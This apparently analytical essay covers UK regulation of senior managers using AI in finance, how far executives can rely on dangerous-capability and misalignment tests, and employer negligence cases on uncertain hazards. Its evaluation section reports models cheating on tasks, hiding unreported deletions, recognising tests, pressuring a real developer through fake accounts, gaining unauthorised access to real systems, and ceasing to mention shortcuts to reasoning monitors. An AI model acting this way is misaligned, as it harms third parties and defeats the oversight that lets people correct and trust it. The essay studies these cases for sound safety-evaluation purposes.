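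The committee had heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of complex, opaque tools. It also seems to have heard that worry about personal liability was discouraging some firms from using AI. Guidance that reassures managers about liability will not necessarily help those who cannot tell whether a tool is safe.

The regulators told the committee that firms did not need a new senior management role for AI. The head of operations usually runs a firm's technology, and the chief risk officer runs its risk controls. But Addleshaw Goddard thinks other senior managers are unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to those two. This is because the duty attaches to the activity in which the breach occurred. If an AI tool wrongly rejects insurance claims, that activity is claims handling, and the executive who runs it may have to answer for a system that colleagues chose and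 a supplier maintains.

### A model that changes every week

A week after the committee reported, the FCA asked for views on how AI could change retail finance, as part of a review led by Sheldon Mills, an executive director. In his 28 January speech, *The FCA’s long term review into AI and retail financial services*, Mills (2026) asked what reasonable steps look like when a model "updates weekly, incorporates components you don't directly control", or changes its behaviour as soon as new data arrives. He said regulators had built their frameworks for systems that updated occasionally and behaved predictably, with responsibility clearly located inside the firm.

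Firms have traditionally validated a model before using it and again at intervals. If a bank tests a lending model in January and the supplier replaces it in February, the manager has good evidence about a model the bank no longer uses. Carlos Abarca at TSB could have asked his supplier for a new letter to replace the out-of-date one, but a manager whose model changes every week needs new evidence every week, and the supplier may not announce the changes.

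Mills's final report in July, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), partly answered the question he had left open in his speech. It found that one-off validation often works poorly for opaque models and for models whose performance changes over time (drift). Mills recommended that the FCA strengthen its expectations of firms, which would have to keep testing AI systems after deployment, use controls that detect when a system moves outside its expected bounds, and have a process for dealing with what they find.

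The bank in the example could keep a fixed set of past loan applications, run them through the model after each update, and suspend the model if the answers shifted too far. It could also insist on a contract that requires notice of changes. Neither step would require the bank to see inside the model. But the fixed set would reveal problems only with applications like those it contained, so the bank would also have to watch what happened to real customers.

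Many firms told Mills that they had little insight into, or control over, the models they bought. He maintains that firms and individuals are still accountable for outcomes. The legal test, however, compares the manager with a competent person in the same circumstances, who would have had no more control over the supplier. It would probably be unfair to blame a manager for a change the supplier concealed, but easier to criticise one who let the bank depend on a supplier that could make such changes when the bank had no means of noticing them.

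### When AI acts instead of advising

Mills describes five levels of autonomy, named after what the human does, and assesses how well the senior managers regime copes at each.

| Level | Human's role | What the AI does | Effect on the senior managers regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Serves as a tool for the human's own tasks | Works effectively |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the human | Works effectively |
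| 3 | Consultant | Recommends an option, and the human decides | Works effectively, though people may need to challenge the AI's output |
| 4 | Approver | Prepares an action, and the human authorises it | Accountability remains clear, but oversight becomes harder |
| 5 | Observer | Acts within set limits while the human monitors | Accountability becomes harder to exercise, and firms may struggle to show meaningful human control |

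He uses "meaningful human control" to mean that people understand a system well enough, and have enough authority over it, to challenge and override what it does. He warns that at the two highest levels, without guidance, the regulator might be unable to work out who was actually responsible for an outcome, or the named managers might have had no real means of controlling it.

Level 4 may be more troublesome than it looks, because approval can become a formality. An employee who has to authorise 400 prepared decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The firm could truthfully report that a human approved every decision, but that would be poor evidence that anyone had considered them. A senior manager who relied on those approvals would need to know how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the AI. The manager could also have known errors added to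 the queue to test whether reviewers caught them.

At level 5, no human approves each action, so the manager has to control the system by setting its limits and permissions beforehand, and by monitoring it and being able to stop it afterwards. The idea of reasonable steps still makes sense, but a regulator investigating a single bad outcome might find no human decision about that customer, only a decision months earlier about what the system was allowed to do.

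None of the firms that responded to the review argued for changing the regime's model of accountability. This is useful evidence that firms can operate under it, but weak evidence that it will work at level 5, because most of their experience is with less autonomous systems. Mills adds that future models may be less opaque and that better assurance tools may help managers take reasonable steps, but a manager approving a system now has to work with the models and tools that exist.

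Mills also argues for personal accountability on grounds that apply well beyond banking. In a technological arms race, a firm might put growth above everything else and treat regulatory penalties as a business expense. A sanction on an individual is harder to absorb, since the firm cannot serve an executive's suspension. AI developers are in such a race, although Mills was writing only about financial firms.

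The review left the decisions to the FCA's board. In *The Mills Review*, the law firm CMS described the application of the reasonable-steps obligation as still open.

### The October paper and its critics

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, is the closest thing so far to the guidance the Treasury Committee requested. It gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the FCA's supervision, its contact with the industry, and schemes in which it helps firms test AI. An analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reproduced in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), identifies three main areas: the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep its services running through a disruption.

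On governance, the main message was that firms were deploying AI faster than they were learning to oversee it. A media alert in *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) summarised the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The FCA's general guidance on reasonable steps already covered these familiar faults, so a competent manager would not have needed a special theory of AI to see that they mattered.

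A firm does not breach a requirement simply because its conduct resembles one of the FCA's examples of poor practice. The examples can still affect a manager's position, because the FCA considers what a manager should have known, and a competent manager would presumably read what the regulator publishes about their area. LawFuel reports that Latham advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations, because supervisors are going to look more closely.

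David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said the paper shines "little light on regulatory expectations" (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Lawyers who advise senior managers have an interest in clearer guidance, but the complaint has some force. The committee had asked about the level of assurance, which is a matter of degree. A manager can learn little from a good example and a poor one about conduct that falls between them, where most disputed cases are likely to be.

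The FCA has reasons for avoiding more detail. Mills argued in his January speech that broad, technology-neutral principles let firms and the regulator adapt as AI changes, and he admitted that "no regulator has a complete picture" of where it is going. He counted more than 20 new frontier models between the start of his review in late 2025 and its end the following summer. A rule that required firms to retest their models every six months, for example, would be far too lax for a model that changed weekly and would waste money on one that never changed. The accountancy firm Buzzacott's *AI in asset management* records that the FCA repeated in June 2026 that it did not intend to write AI-specific rules.

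These are good arguments against detailed rules, but they are weaker against worked examples of difficult cases. The FCA could describe a hard decision and explain what it would have expected of the manager, without requiring anyone to follow the example. TheCityUK, which represents UK financial services, told the review that some of its members wanted non-binding scenarios, while others wanted any clarification to address clearly defined problems supported by evidence. Firms might treat a scenario as a rule anyway and follow steps that did not suit their own systems. The FCA would also be committing itself to a view of simplified facts, when real cases are usually messier. Even so, a manager would probably learn more from an honest discussion of one borderline case than from several examples of obviously bad management.

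### A tool that fails one customer in twenty

Addleshaw Goddard offers a good candidate for such a scenario. A senior manager approves an AI tool that makes decisions about customers. The tool tested well and made decisions much faster during the pilot. Advisers have warned the manager that it may perform unexpectedly in some cases because of limitations that nobody can yet remove, and the firm has put imperfect safeguards in place. Once the tool is in use, the average wait for a decision falls from a month to two days. The result is the same as it would have been without the tool in 95 per cent of cases, but in the other 5 per cent the tool fails badly and causes serious harm.

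The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not "personally culpable", a phrase from the FCA's guidance on its conduct rules, but accepts that this is arguable. Under the duty of responsibility, the regulator would have to show that the bad decisions put the manager's firm in breach and name a step the manager failed to take.

The percentages make the tool look better than it is. Suppose it decides 10,000 insurance claims a year. About 9,500 customers get the same decision they would have received anyway, about four weeks sooner, and 500 are seriously harmed. Whether faster decisions justify that harm depends on what the 500 lose. A wrongly refused claim that the insurer corrects and pays a month later is very different from one that causes somebody to lose their home.

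The pilot's apparent success also needs explaining. If the tool had been failing 5 per cent of the time during the pilot, a trial of 100 claims would have had a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one failure. The firm may have measured speed and never checked whether the decisions were right. In that case, the manager approved the tool on evidence that did not address the risk in the warning, which would count heavily against them. The pilot may instead have left out the most complicated claims, and the manager's position would then depend on whether a competent person would have noticed the omission. Or the supplier may have changed the tool after the pilot, which would make the approval easier to defend and shift attention to the monitoring.

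How specific the warning is also matters. Advice that the tool "may perform unexpectedly in some cases" applies to almost any AI system and gives a manager little to act on, although a competent manager would probably ask which cases and how many. If the advisers had replied that the tool was likely to mishandle claims from recently bereaved customers, the manager could have sent those claims to human staff. The firm might not have been able to fix the limitation, but it did not have to expose every customer to it. A manager who knew which customers were at risk and included them anyway would be in a much worse position than one whose tool failed at random.

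The most important fact missing from the hypothetical is probably what happened after launch. At 10,000 claims a year, the tool would decide about 190 a week and get nine or ten of them badly wrong. If staff had rechecked 50 randomly chosen decisions each week, they would have had a more than 90% chance of finding at least one of these errors in the first week. Rechecking takes little effort, and a manager who had received the warning had a specific reason to do it. The duty covers stopping breaches as well as preventing them, so leaving the tool running could have been unreasonable even if launching it was reasonable.

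On the facts given, the approval looks defensible if the pilot checked the quality of the decisions and the safeguards were those a competent manager would have chosen. The 5 per cent figure became known only later, so a regulator should not assume the manager had it at the time. Leaving the tool running for a year without finding the failures would be very hard to defend. Addleshaw Goddard points out that investigating a supplier's "black box" product in detail may be unrealistic, but an insurer can recheck its own decisions without knowing how the product works.

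### Using a model and building one

All of this guidance is for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their own operations or services, rather than for the developers that build the models. The FCA said in its *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026), which invited comments for the Mills Review, that it is not responsible for the wider oversight of AI or of model providers. The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers brought under the critical third parties regime, which lets financial regulators oversee suppliers whose failure could threaten the whole financial system. That would bring a developer's services to banks under supervision, but it would not make the developer's executives personally answerable.

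A developer can also become a financial firm through what it sells. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Some of these products may need FCA authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they develop. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) explains that a company cannot avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. The regulator repeated that when a firm uses agents, the obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers, according to *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser,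 2026).

An AI company that let its assistant arrange loans might therefore have to become an authorised firm, and its senior managers could then owe the duty of responsibility. That duty would concern breaches of financial regulation, such as arranging unsuitable loans, and would not make the FCA responsible for judging whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack. If the company put its financial business in a separate subsidiary, the executive who decided to release the model might hold no regulated role there.

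If a future law gave developers' executives a similar duty, only some of the guidance for banks would apply to them. A developer decides when to update its model and can test it however it likes, so its executives would have less excuse than a bank's for not knowing that the model had changed. But they would know much less than a bank's executives about how people will use the model. An insurer chooses the task, knows its customers and can go back to having people make the decisions. A developer that releases a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use, and if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it cannot take them back.

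The two kinds of firm also depend on each other's information. A bank's manager will often have little to rely on except the developer's account of its own testing, and so is in much the same position as Abarca was with his supplier's letter. The developer's executive cannot blame a supplier for that account and has to judge whether the tests behind it were good enough.

That judgement is harder for the worst dangers than in the insurance example. An insurer can recheck 50 claims a week and soon learn if its tool is failing. An executive deciding whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon has no series of past cases to sample and cannot wait for the first failure, so the decision has to rest largely on test results from before release.

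## How far can an executive rely on tests for dangerous capabilities and misalignment?

Before a release, an executive at an AI developer usually has results from two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what the model can do, and misalignment tests look for signs of what it would do given the chance. Both are much better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. A model that takes over a well-defended simulated network has the skill to do so, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it lacks the skill, because the testers might have stopped too early or set the wrong task.

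The decision to release a model usually rests on tests that found no dangerous capabilities or misalignment, and no reasonable-steps law yet specifies how much weight an AI executive should give those results. If a duty like the British one applied, the executive would have to reach a reasonable conclusion from the information available. That would require at least a rough idea of how often such tests miss real problems.

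### What the tests measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, tests cyber capabilities on "ranges", which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a range that tests whether a model can find and use an attack route without human help. The network's design went through a security review, and nobody deliberately planted a way in. Success on such a range is strong evidence of skill, although real networks also have staff watching for intruders. Tests for help with biological weapons give less direct evidence, because nobody can let a model assist with a real weapon and see whether it works.

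Testers looking for misalignment typically put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and count how often it does. Gray Swan, a security company, launched a public tracker of such tests in December 2026. Its cheating test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

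A gap that wide helps anyone choose between models. It is much weaker evidence about whether the low-scoring model would resist its developer's control if the stakes were high, because deleting a colleague's file is a poor proxy for that.

### Why a clean result can be wrong

The simplest cause of a false negative is poor elicitation, which means the testers did not draw out the model's full ability. They may have given the model too little time, unsuitable software tools, or too few attempts. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five will still fail 12 times in a row about 7 per cent of the time, and a criminal can try far more than 12 times. Safeguards can also hide an ability, because a model that refuses to help looks harmless until somebody gets round the refusal. AISI therefore switched off the cyber safeguards for its tests.

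A model may also do badly on a test on purpose. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked for this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, using AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also detected many cases of cheating. METR became more confident in its results after OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", but those answers came from the company whose model was under test. The supplier's letter that Carlos Abarca relied on at TSB had a similar weakness.

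Tests may also not resemble real use. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released before GPT-6.2 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but says its abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". On AISI's hardened network, the same model succeeded in every run it completed. The two results may not conflict, because the tests were different and "hardened" can mean many things. But an executive who had seen only Irregular's result could easily have concluded that well-defended networks were safe from this model.

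A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Recognising a test makes it possible for a model to behave better because of it, but does not mean that it will.

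An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it is to tell whether a model has become safer or is behaving well because it recognises a test. AISI had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the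 models' awareness that they were in a test. If awareness explains it, the test has become worse at detecting the problem, and the scores alone cannot settle which explanation is true.

Tests of a model's motives are also difficult because researchers have not agreed what to measure, whereas a cyber range has a clear end point. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she thinks it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

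Searches of models' past activity can also produce false negatives. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

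Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding anything else as severe. The wider search is much more reassuring, but if Claude tends to overlook some kind of misbehaviour, the search could have missed every instance of it. The July search had missed the fourth incident because staff had not included the right transcripts, so even an executive without technical training could have asked how they chose what to search.

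### What a clean result is worth

The value of a clean test result depends on three numbers. Suppose an executive believes there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. A test catches the capability in 70 per cent of models that have it and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of models without it. These figures are invented because nobody has reliable ones for a real release.

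Imagine 1,000 models like this one. The capability is present in 100 of them, and the test misses it in 30. Of the 900 without the capability, 855 get a clean result. That makes 885 clean results, of which 30 are wrong, so a model that passes still has about a 3.4 per cent chance of being dangerous. With *p* for the chance before the test, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the formula is:

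chance of danger after a clean result = *p*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The table keeps the 10 per cent starting chance and the 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and changes only the catch rate.

| Catch rate | Dangerous models cleared, out of 100 | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 30 | 3.4% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.5% |
| 30% | 70 | 7.6% |
| 5% | 95 | 10% |

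At a catch rate of 30 per cent, a clean result barely lowers the executive's estimate from the original 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, the test is worthless because it flags dangerous models no more often than safe ones. In every row, the test report could be the same, stating that the testers found no dangerous capability.

The false-alarm rate matters much less here. With a catch rate of 70 per cent, raising it from 5 to 20 per cent increases the remaining risk only from 3.4 to 4.0 per cent. The starting chance matters a great deal. If it were 30 per cent, the same clean result would leave a risk of about 12 per cent. But the starting chance is largely a matter of judgement, and experts differ on it. An executive should press the evaluators for the catch rate because it is a fact about the test, though evaluators usually do not know it.

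A developer can try to estimate a test's detection rate by training models to have hidden faults and giving them to testers who do not know what the faults are. If the testers find 7 out of 10, the natural estimate is 70 per cent, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. In the example, the remaining risk would then be between about 0.8 and 7 per cent. Planted faults may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, so even a large trial could overstate the detection rate.

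Running more tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. Two independent tests that each catch the capability 70 per cent of the time, with the same false-alarm rate, would reduce the risk to about 1.1 per cent. If the model recognises both tests and deliberately underperforms on both, the second adds nothing and the risk stays at 3.4 per cent.

The same issue arises in written safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that hidden, pervasive and severe misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. It combines several lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, and considers each enough to make the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable as long as they do not share a blind spot. One possible blind spot, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that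 models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use AI monitors to read it. These monitors can detect a plan to cheat before anyone notices the result. This works only while models keep writing such plans down, and in October 2026 Google described how ordinary training can make models less likely to do so.

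*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a good score without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

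The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of training, the language of cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often.

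A monitor that relied on the model's own account could have caught at most about 89 per cent of the shortcuts at the start of training, and at most about 64 per cent at the end. An executive who saw only the 61 per cent fall would not have known this, and would probably have congratulated the team.

The finding comes from a small run that produced no released model, and the 26 per cent figure covers signs of shortcuts, not confirmed ones. The comparison explains why the model mentioned shortcuts less, but not why signs of them became more common. Monitors can also inspect a model's actions instead of its writing, which would catch some of the shortcuts it doesn't mention. Google cited the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

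Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon itself did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The clean result is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on the same unknown catch rate. The training problem is not confined to Google. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi lists the exposure of models' reasoning to grading pressure among the topics of Anthropic's August report.

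### Low risk, but for what reason?

Anthropic stated in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR reviewed that part of the report in October, and the reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

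They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

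Even if an executive truthfully tells a board that independent reviewers agreed the risk was low, the board would still need to know why the reviewers found the model safe. If it is safe only because it is not yet capable of much harm, that gives no assurance about its successor, which the company is building to be more capable. Safety that came from successful training would be a better sign for the next model, though still not a guarantee.

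Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. The criticisms are therefore credible, but METR had less opportunity to find problems than it would have had with wider access.

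METR had reached a similar position in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. The argument drew on a staff survey that METR criticised for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

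By November METR had much greater access, and its agreement had become more qualified. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR added that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Outsiders therefore have to take much on trust. A senior executive at Anthropic can normally ask for the unredacted version, and would have little excuse for not reading it.

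These reviews still count in Anthropic's favour. METR agreed three times that the risk was low, and it had shown it was willing to criticise the company's reasoning. An executive who relied on that agreement for a decision about the July models would have a respectable defence. The defence would be much weaker if the executive used the same agreement to support releasing a more capable model the following spring.

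A careful reviewer can assess only what somebody has found. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged its evidence to be "generally clearly represented" (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). The incident that Anthropic discovered in August had happened two months before that review and involved an early version of the same model. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating for one category of risk, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models.

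### How quickly results go out of date

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a series of harder simulations, or cyber ranges, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber-defence agency. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of them (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, 2026).

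GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, so a criminal with access to an equally capable model and no safeguards would not need much money. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

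The conditions favoured the models in some respects. Their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. AISI points out that the results do not reflect how the models perform with the safeguards used for the public. An executive should therefore not read 12 out of 12 as the chance that a customer could break into a real company. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the change from one generation to the next was large.

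Sol's failures probably reflected what it could do on that range fairly accurately, but anyone who used them to predict its successor's abilities would have been badly misled. A clean result can also go out of date for the tested model itself, because users may later give it better tools or find ways around its safeguards.

OpenAI's own ratings also changed. It had rated Sol and earlier models "High" for cyber risk, but after tests and expert assessments of Astra, it concluded that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", according to SiliconANGLE. One way for a model to reach "Critical", the next level, is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. Treating a model as dangerous until the evidence excludes the danger is sensible when tests may miss things, because a developer that waited for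 proof of the capability would be relying on those tests to catch it.

Results are changing so fast that a single assessment at launch is a weak basis for months of use. METR (2026) said in its June progress report that reviewing a company periodically looks more promising than a one-off review when it releases a model. An executive who approves a release on good evidence should therefore also decide when that evidence needs replacing.

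### What an executive can ask

A competent non-specialist does not have to design the tests or follow every technical detail. Several useful questions need no expertise beyond a willingness to persist until the answer makes sense:

- How hard did you try to get the best out of the model, and was it still improving with more time or attempts when you stopped? If it was, the result shows the least it can do.
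- Which version did you test, were its safeguards on, and what has changed since?
- How many planted faults did you look for, and how many did you find? "Seven out of ten" is a far better answer than "our methods are robust".
- Did the model show signs of recognising the test, and did it behave differently when it did?
- Has training rewarded or penalised the written reasoning that your monitors read?
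- What could you not see or publish, and who had the power to stop you?
- If the risk is low, is that because the model cannot do the harm, would not do it, or could not get past the safeguards? What would make that stop being true?

Developers and outside evaluators already raise these questions. Google's October report has sections on elicitation, outside testing, and whether models recognise tests or deliberately underperform, and METR was already asking OpenAI a checklist of questions in 2025. If a reasonable-steps duty applied to AI developers, an executive who had asked no such questions would struggle to argue that no competent person would have thought to ask them.

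Other questions have no good answer yet. Evaluators cannot reliably estimate how often their tests would catch severe misalignment that arose by accident and that the model conceals, because they have no collection of confirmed cases to try the tests on. They also cannot show how a model would behave if it were certain that nobody was testing it. And they cannot predict how much more the next model will be able to do. For example, a model beat Zero Energy sooner than AISI expected.

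An executive could hardly be at fault for not knowing what share of dangerous capabilities the tests catch if nobody knows. The danger is that this uncertainty gets lost as the result passes up the company. For example, an evaluator writes that the tests found no dangerous capability but might have missed one, a manager shortens this to "no dangerous capability found", and the board hears that the model is safe. An executive who has asked about the tests' catch rate and learned that it is unknown can make sure the board hears that too.

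## When does an uncertain danger become one an executive must act on?

Scientific uncertainty excuses inaction only for a time. English judges have had to decide how long in cases where workers sued employers for exposing them to hazards that scientists were still measuring. The judge fixes a date of knowledge, from which the employer knew or should have known of the danger, and then allows a reasonable period to act. An employer that has still done nothing by the end of it is liable for the harm that follows.

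These cases govern negligence claims by workers against UK employers. The defendants are companies, not individual managers, and the cases do not cover an AI developer's decisions about the public. They apply to an AI executive only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close because a reasonable-steps standard also depends on what a competent person would have known at the time.

### The reasonable and prudent employer

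The usual starting point is *Stokes v GKN* (1968), a claim over the death of a factory worker who developed cancer after years of contact with oil. The factory's doctor knew of the risk but had not warned the workers. Mr Justice Swanwick set out a test that all sides still accepted in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a UK Supreme Court case about factory noise.

Swanwick compared the employer with a reasonable and prudent one, which thinks actively about its workers' safety in light of what it knows or ought to know. Such an employer may follow a general practice long followed without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be clearly bad. Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably abreast of it and "not be too slow to apply it". An employer that knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions. Swanwick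 also expected employers to weigh the risk against the cost and effectiveness of each precaution.

In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), Mr Justice Mustill used this test to set the date from which an employer's inaction became negligent. Shipyard workers had been going deaf for generations, and the industry had long treated deafness as part of the job. He thought 1951, when a usable earplug reached the British market, was too early. He thought 1973 was too late, because the problem and several remedies had by then been well known for years. He chose 1963, when the Ministry of Labour published the booklet *Noise and the Worker* and reasonably effective ear protection was available.

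Mustill's date therefore depended on a remedy as well as a known danger. Shipyards could have prevented deafness earlier by closing, but nobody expected them to. AI executives, by contrast, can usually delay a release or stop an experiment, even when nobody knows how to make the model safe. Delay may be expensive, but it is a much more realistic precaution than closing a shipyard.

Mustill added that an employer must keep up to date, but that courts should be slow to blame it "for not ploughing a lone furrow". He applied this to investigation as well as precautions, so an employer is not necessarily negligent for failing to investigate something that nobody else in the industry is investigating.

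### Hearing loss below the official limit

Stephanie Baker started work at a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, when she was 15. For 18 years the noise around her averaged 85 decibels, or slightly more, over an eight-hour day. It caused slight hearing loss and contributed a little to her tinnitus, and the trial judge valued the injury at £5,000. Hers was the only one of seven test claims against four companies in which the judge found that noise at work had damaged the claimant's hearing.

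In 1972 the Department of Employment published a code of practice that limited noise exposure to 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so 90 decibels carries about three times the sound energy of 85. The code warned that the limit would not remove all risk, because some people's ears are much more vulnerable than others'. In 1975 a government advisory committee called 90 "by no means ideal" but kept it, partly to concentrate limited resources on workers in louder places. A British Standard published in 1976 gave employers a way to estimate how many people would suffer hearing loss at lower levels.

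The European Commission proposed an 85-decibel limit in 1982 and withdrew it in 1984 after objections from industry. Member states agreed on a milder version in 1986 that required employers to make ear protectors available above 85 decibels and workers to wear them above 90. British officials consulted on it until June 1988, and the new regulations took effect on 1 January 1990.

Throughout Baker's 18 years of exposure, anyone who read the official guidance could learn that noise below 90 decibels might cause some people to lose hearing. The judges disagreed about when employers had to act on that information.

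| Judges | When average employers became liable in negligence | When better-informed employers became liable |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge, 2007 | 1 January 1990 | Start of 1985 |
| Court of Appeal, 2009 | January 1988 | Late 1983 |
| Supreme Court majority, 2011 | 1 January 1990 | Start of 1985 |
| Supreme Court minority, 2011 | Late 1970s | Late 1970s |

The Supreme Court voted three to two to restore the trial judge's dates, and Baker lost because her employer was considered average. Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, held that a reasonable employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s because it was official and clear. Factory inspectors concentrated on workplaces above 90 decibels, and one consulting engineer testified that he had always advised employers to work to that figure. None of the four companies had asked which of its workers were at risk below the limit, or how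 great the risk was, but the trial judge held that the code excused them from doing so.

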